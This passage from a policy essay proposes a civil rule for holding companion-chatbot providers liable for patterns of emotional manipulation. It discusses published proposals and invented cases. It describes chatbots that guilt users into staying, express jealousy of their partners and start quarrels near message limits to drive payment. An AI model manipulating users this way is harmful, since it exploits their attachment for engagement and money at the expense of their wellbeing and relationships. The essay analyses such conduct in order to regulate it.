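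The harm from a false alarm depends on how the app responds. If the app asks a user what she thinks before it offers advice, she may be mildly annoyed. If it cuts off a companion she finds helpful, the detector has caused harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify the most serious ones.

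### Access to the logs

Real chat logs are the best evidence of what a chatbot told a user over months, but they are also among the most private records a company can hold. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that collecting long histories threatens privacy, but that researchers can't evaluate the AI as ordinary users experience it without them. Asking users to donate their chats respects their choice, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The chats may also contain the secrets of other people, such as a boyfriend or mother, who haven't consented to sharing them.

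Providers can monitor chats without handing them to outsiders, but a system that identifies emotionally dependent users also identifies the customers least likely to cancel after a price rise. Nguyen and colleagues warn that providers could use these signals to increase engagement. They recommend collecting little data, telling users about the monitoring and giving them some control over it.

As a compromise, independent researchers could run their own detectors inside a provider's systems and take away only statistics. The statistics would have to show how many users experienced several tactics repeatedly, not just a total for each tactic. McGlynn and colleagues propose a public research institute to oversee safety testing, and such an institute could do this work without depending on a provider's goodwill.

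For an individual complaint, the user could hand over her own chat history, but an investigator would probably have to get the persona's instructions and the dates of model updates from the provider.

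## Designing a pattern-based standard for companion chatbots

An investigator needs a legal test to apply to a user's chat history, the persona's instructions and the dates of every update. The rule below is built from existing law, but no legislature has adopted it. It takes from the Scottish and New South Wales offences the course of conduct and the focus on likely effects, from section 76 the test of knowledge, and from consumer law the practice of adding up harm across all of a company's customers. A regulator would enforce it as a civil rule, so it would not require proof of an intimate relationship or carry a prison sentence.

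1. The provider is liable for how its service treats a user, even if another user wrote the persona.
2. There must be a course of conduct towards one user that exploits her attachment, guilt or fear of loss to keep her talking, make her pay or turn her away from other people.
3. The pressure must occur on at least two days. It must also either continue after she has objected or combine at least two kinds, such as guilt about leaving and jealousy of her friends.
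4. Taken together, the conduct must be likely to cause serious distress, or a substantial loss of freedom in daily life, to an appreciable number of the users who receive it. Proof that it did so to the user who complains is also enough.
5. The provider must have known about the conduct and its effects, or have been able to discover them through reasonable testing, monitoring and handling of complaints.
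6. The provider has a defence if an adult knowingly chose the behaviour and could easily stop it, if the provider corrected the problem promptly, or if the pressure was a reasonable response to a danger to the user.

Liability rests with the provider because nobody else controls the whole course of conduct. Someone outside the company who publishes a jealous character can't read the chats, switch off the notifications or change the message limit. The regulator could consider the app's own features alongside the character's messages, so a paywall and a character's plea could form part of the same pattern. A company that buys an app would be liable for any such conduct it allowed to continue.

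The second element leaves out warmth, flattery and constant availability, although all three can make people dependent. It also leaves out teasers, which rely on curiosity. An incident-based rule would deal with teasers more simply, such as by requiring a companion to let the conversation end when a user repeats a goodbye. Threats of suicide also belong under an incident-based rule, because a single threat is enough for a violation.

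Saying goodbye again after the chatbot pleads with the user to stay would count as an objection. Users would not need to complain formally, since people who feel guilty about leaving are unlikely to write to customer services. The phrase "appreciable number" covers a possessive character with millions of users even if it seriously harms only one in a thousand. The alternative test, actual harm to the complainant, protects someone who reacts unusually badly, but only if the provider knew or should have discovered what was happening to them.

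### Why repetition alone is too weak

A simpler rule would treat any two manipulative replies in a week as a pattern. If a user says goodbye *n* times a week, and each goodbye has the same independent probability *p* of getting a manipulative reply, the probability that the rule covers that week is 1 − (1 − *p*)^n − *np*(1 − *p*)^(n−1). For a user who says goodbye twice a day, *n* is 14.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports an average rate of 37.4% in its audit. With *p* = 0.374 and *n* = 14, the probability of no manipulative reply is about 0.0014 and the probability of exactly one is about 0.0119, which leaves about 99% for two or more. Under the simpler rule, almost every such user would count as having suffered a pattern of manipulation within a week, including people who had heard "You're leaving already?" twice and not been bothered by it.

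The result depends on the app. The probability falls to 58% at Chai's rate of 13.5% and exceeds 99.9% at PolyBuzz's rate of 59%. Even under a stricter definition of manipulation that counted only guilt induction, which occurs in roughly 8% of goodbyes, about 30% of these users would encounter two examples within a week and about 94% within four weeks.

Both assumptions are doubtful. If 37.4% of characters pleaded at every goodbye and the rest never did, only 37.4% of users would face two or more pleas a week, and each of them would face 14. Saying goodbye 14 times a week is also unusual, because most chats contain no farewell. A user who said goodbye in 12% of her chats would need about 117 chats a week to say it 14 times.

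Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the law required ten manipulative replies out of 14, only about 1% of users would reach that number by chance at the average rate, but a provider could then tune its characters to plead nine times a week. A count measures how much pressure a user has faced, and the other elements are meant to establish whether that pressure was persistent or varied enough to restrict her.

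### Three invented cases

Martin, a 71-year-old widower, talks to a companion called Ada for two hours every evening. Ada remembers his wife's name and asks about his knee. When he says he is spending the weekend with old colleagues, Ada gives a reply that Knox and colleagues suggest for a responsibly designed companion: "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." Martin has given up his bowls club because he prefers his evenings with Ada, and he would be devastated if the app closed.

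The provider has not broken the rule. Martin may well be dependent on Ada, but the service has never used his attachment to pressure him, and an occasional "Already?" would not change that. The rule therefore does not protect users who become dependent through warmth alone, and they may be the majority. Protecting them would mean making providers liable for supplying good company, which would be hard to justify to Martin.

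Hannah, who is 26, has a companion chatbot called Luca. On most nights for the past six weeks, Luca has protested when she said goodnight, and again when she repeated it. When she is out with her boyfriend, the app sends her messages from Luca asking why she prefers her boyfriend. Her free account allows 30 messages a day, and Luca often starts a quarrel shortly before she runs out, so she has to pay for more to make up. She has twice told Luca to leave her boyfriend out of it and has complained to the provider once. She now sees her boyfriend less, sleeps badly and has spent £90 on extra messages.

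This is a breach, even though a moderator would probably approve each message. The pressure combines guilt, jealousy and payment, and it continued after Hannah objected. The quarrels need the most careful proof. Suppose that on days when Hannah used all 30 messages, 18 of her 24 quarrels began in the last ten messages, compared with about eight if they had been spread evenly. The regulator would have to prove only that the provider could have found this pattern and left it in place, not that anyone planned it.

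The regulator could order the provider to stop the jealous notifications, refund the £90 and let users finish a quarrel without paying. It could also make the provider search its logs for other users who had experienced the same combination of practices, which would probably do more good than any remedy for Hannah. A fine would be appropriate if the provider ignored the order or had known about the problem for months. Compensation for her lost sleep or strained relationship would require proof that Luca caused them, and she and her boyfriend may have been drifting apart anyway.

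Owen, who is 34, asks a companion app to play a jealous vampire. Before the story starts, the app explains that the character will sulk and make accusations, asks whether people in Owen's real life are off limits, and gives him a command that turns the jealousy off. He enjoys three weeks of scenes about fictional rivals. Then the vampire accuses him of caring too much about a real colleague, and Owen writes, "Stop, I mean it."

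If the app responds to Owen's complaint by dropping the subject and asking him, out of character, whether he wants to keep the jealousy, the provider has a good defence. If the accusations resume the next evening and continue for a fortnight because the persona's instructions outweigh his complaint, the provider can't rely on informed choice for anything after his objection. It could still have relied on prompt correction if it had fixed the fault within a few days. If Owen were 15, his choice would not be a defence.

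Owen may also want the vampire tonight but, on reflection, wish he didn't. Knox and colleagues point out that designers who give users whatever they ask for may neglect what those users would prefer to want. Asking Owen once a month, outside the story, whether he still wants the vampire would let him reconsider without forcing anyone else's judgement on him, though some users would find even that irritating.

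### Four published proposals

Huntington uses family law for its experience with attachment and unequal power. One of its lessons is that a state that leaves a relationship alone has chosen to leave power with whoever already holds it. She does not propose a family law claim against a chatbot, and she told Columbia University that chatbots should not be treated like spouses or siblings. For adults, she suggests light measures such as warning labels and messages that direct users to help in a crisis. For minors, she would consider age limits and designs that make a chatbot seem less human. Her footnotes cite examples from Megan Garcia's complaint, including a chatbot that doesn't write in the first person and an app that doesn't show the three dots that indicate typing.

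Her approach could work through state agencies, design rules or the courts, and what a claimant or regulator must prove depends on which a state chooses. She leaves open whether the law should address emotional abuse by companions. Recognising it can validate victims and deter abusers, but it can also invite false accusations. She thinks some of the usual difficulties are smaller with chatbots, because companies appear to keep records of the conversations and the burden would fall on them instead of on poor families. If a state adopted only her lighter measures, Hannah would get a warning label, which would be of little use to her because she already knows that Luca is software.

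Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care. A provider would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in its users' best interests, and following a checklist would not be enough. They would limit this duty through the established legal ideas of reasonableness and unconscionability, which concerns exploiting another person's weakness. Regulators and industry would develop guidance together. The proposal leaves a detailed scheme for later work, so it does not settle who would enforce the duty or what a successful claimant would receive.

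The duty would almost certainly cover Hannah. Unlike the model rule, it might also help Martin if his provider trebled the price after learning how much he relied on Ada. But "best interests" is a demanding standard for entertainment. A provider could not easily show that a jealous vampire was in Owen's best interests, any more than a publisher could show it of a horror novel. Fraser and colleagues also describe how Britain set out to create a broad duty of care for online platforms, but pressure for certainty turned it into fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they follow them.

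McGlynn and colleagues have drafted the most complete proposal, a criminal offence of dangerously deploying an AI chatbot. Deployment means creating, supplying or otherwise making a chatbot available, and it lasts as long as the chatbot remains available. Deployment is dangerous if there is a substantial risk that the chatbot will generate any of several kinds of content, including content that causes or contributes to serious psychological harm to a user. The prosecution would not have to prove intent or knowledge. A provider could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps. The court could consider the provider's testing, whether it released the product in stages, how it enforced its policies and what it fixed afterwards.

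Individuals such as chief executives could face up to five years in prison. The draft also lets anyone who is or may be a victim sue for an injunction and for damages for anxiety and financial loss. McGlynn and colleagues compare the offence with existing crimes of endangerment, such as dangerous driving and selling unsafe food, and with the offence of failing to prevent bribery, which companies can defend against by showing they had adequate procedures.

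The draft covers patterns better than section 76 does, because psychological harm can come from the content as a whole. It also avoids the problem of a small risk to each of many users, but it is too broad. If a chatbot has tens of millions of users, there is a substantial risk that something it generates will contribute to serious harm to one of them. Nearly every popular chatbot might therefore count as dangerous, and guilt would depend on the defence.

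McGlynn and colleagues are also inconsistent about who must prove that defence. According to their explanation, the provider need only produce enough evidence to raise it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But their draft requires the defendant to "prove" that it took all reasonable steps, which would ordinarily be a heavier burden. That wording needs to change because a conviction could lead to prison.

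In *A Liability Framework for AI Companions*, Gordon-Tapiero proposes using product liability. A companion built to maximise engagement and encourage dependence could have a defective design, and a company that knew its product harmed vulnerable users could be liable for failing to warn them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, judges would apply this framework in claims by harmed consumers. Courts would decide case by case what counts as a defect. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a bipartisan American bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would class AI systems as products and also let state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue.

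Harm from a companion chatbot would not be enough to prove a defect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that the test should be whether a safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, and that adequately warned consumers don't expect a product to be free of risk. This approach is sensible for most products but awkward for companion chatbots, because a provider might warn users that characters "may express jealousy" and then argue that Luca behaved as consumers expected.

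Knox and colleagues describe further obstacles in American courts. Makers of video games, fast food and social media have often defeated similar claims by arguing that the claimant was already prone to the behaviour, that the harm was not foreseeable or that the risk was obvious. Gamblers rarely win when they sue casinos over addiction. A claim for purely emotional harm requires that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk and behaved in a way that a civilised community would find intolerable. Claims for failure to warn have done better recently where a company knew of the danger and did nothing. Hannah's complaint to the provider would therefore help her, but a lawyer might not take her case because she lost only £90 and some sleep.

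| Proposal | Who enforces it | What they must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's use of family law | State agencies, legislatures or courts | Depends on the measure | Warnings and crisis messages for adults, and possible age limits and design rules for minors |
| Fraser and colleagues' duty of care | Not settled | Failure to take reasonable steps or act in users' best interests | Not settled |
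| McGlynn and colleagues' offence | Prosecutors, and victims through civil claims | Deployment with a substantial risk of harmful content | Fines, prison, injunctions and damages |
| Gordon-Tapiero's product liability | Harmed consumers | A defective design or missing warning that caused harm | Mainly damages |
| The model rule | A regulator | A course of conduct, its likely or actual effect, and what the provider knew or should have known | Correction orders, refunds and fines |

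The model rule is closest to the duty of care but has a narrower trigger, so it is easier to enforce but covers less harm. It could operate alongside product liability, since a regulator can stop a pattern early and a court can compensate someone who is seriously injured. The case for adding a criminal offence is weaker while regulators have so little experience telling a harmful companion from a merely clingy one.

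### Vagueness, free speech and adult choice

Providers' lawyers would object that several of the rule's phrases are vague, including "appreciable number" and "serious distress". *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticises chatbot bills for "nebulous definitions" of harm. The complaint is fair, because a company should be able to tell in advance whether its product is lawful.

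A regulator could publish worked examples, such as the cases of Martin, Hannah and Owen, and explain how it would measure the share of opportunities in which a chatbot applies pressure. It could also first order specific changes and fine the provider only if it failed to make them, except where the provider already knew that it was causing serious harm. Some uncertainty would remain about where affection becomes guilt-tripping, and cautious companies might make their characters colder than the rule requires.

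In the United States, free speech is a more serious obstacle. Knox and colleagues note that the First Amendment protects video game stories and social media content, which has helped defeat earlier lawsuits. Huntington cites Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo's argument that the amendment probably also protects what bots generate, because the doctrine is based more on the audience's interests than on the speaker. A rule against messages that express jealousy restricts speech because of its content, and American courts apply their strictest test to such laws.

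Lamo and Calo's reasoning also suggests a reply. If the law protects a chatbot's messages for the reader's sake, that protection should weaken once the reader has asked for them to stop. Owen has an interest in reading about a jealous vampire, but little interest in receiving accusations he has told the app to end. The regulator could also concentrate on features that are less like speech, such as when the app sends notifications, how it limits messages and whether its off switch works. In Hannah's case, an order about notifications and payment would be much safer than one about which feelings Luca may express.

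Claimants already make a similar distinction. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that they argue human-like design, persistent memory and features that prolong engagement fall outside Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for users' posts. This matters for characters that users write, because a platform could otherwise say it was only hosting someone else's work. A court might still find that a rule about emotional pressure restricts too much fiction. If so, US courts could strike the rule down even if European courts, which may weigh free expression against other interests, upheld it.

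Adults may also object that their relationships are their own business. Huntington accepts that an adult might choose a possessive companion, but thinks the law has more reason to deny minors that choice. The defence of informed choice draws the same distinction between adults and minors, but ticking a consent box is not enough to establish it.

Ambrose opposes making every user prove their age, partly because chatbots would have to collect more personal information. The model rule would need fewer age checks than a law that protects only children, because its basic protections cover everybody. A provider would have to establish a user's age only if it wanted to rely on that user's choice of a possessive character. Ambrose's alternative is a setting that parents can turn on in a child's device to tell apps the user is underage. This would intrude less on adults, but it would not protect children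 whose parents had not turned it on.

### Useful companions, small providers and sudden endings

A badly enforced rule could take away companions that people need. Knox and colleagues describe voice-based chatbots that have shown promise in helping autistic adolescents manage daily routines and practise conversation. New York State gives older people ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. Huntington reports that the state has made the pilot a permanent programme with $700,000 in its budget. ElliQ also helps its users call and message their relatives, so it may bring them into closer contact with other people.

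The model rule would allow these products to be warm, remember their users and encourage them to take their pills. A nervous provider might remove memory and affection anyway, because a cold companion creates less legal risk. After a provider corrects its product, the regulator should therefore check what users have lost as well as what pressure they have escaped. A correction that ended complaints about the companion's jealousy would still be a poor one if many users said the companion no longer helped them get through the day.

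Large companies can afford testing and monitoring more easily than small ones. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states and warns that a patchwork of rules would complicate compliance. One national rule would be cheaper for everyone, though Huntington thinks state action is more likely. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because lonely users are no safer with a small company's chatbot than with a large one's.

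What counts as reasonable could depend on how many users a product has and how intimate it is. A developer with 500 users might have to read every complaint, run a standard set of test conversations supplied free by the regulator, and keep a record of updates. A company with 20 million users could pay for long simulations and independent audits. Some of the most useful corrections would cost either of them very little, such as turning off notifications that express jealousy, which requires no research and may even save money.

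Enforcement could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Knox and colleagues warn that suddenly losing a companion might contribute to the suicide of someone who relied on it for support. Fraser and colleagues say that providers have often made major changes abruptly, and that restrictions should come in gradually, with adequate notice. A regulator that shut Luca down overnight would end Hannah's quarrels, but it would also take away a character she still cares about.

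The regulator should therefore order the smallest change that would stop the pressure. The provider could remove the jealousy and the paid reconciliations, tell Hannah plainly what had changed and why, and let her keep her chat history. It would have to block encouragement of self-harm and threats of suicide immediately, but could usually do so without deleting the companion. The regulator should close a service only if the provider could not or would not correct serious harm, and users would need warning and a way to reach human support before it closed.

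A companion sometimes has to be shut down, for instance because its provider has gone bankrupt. Drawing on the Tamagotchi toy, Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion's character could reach the end of its story or gradually want more time to itself. Some Tamagotchi creatures grew up, found a partner and moved away without dying, which gave their owners a happier ending than a dead pet. An adult might find such an ending childish or feel abandoned again, so a provider should test it with volunteers and let users choose a plain notice instead.
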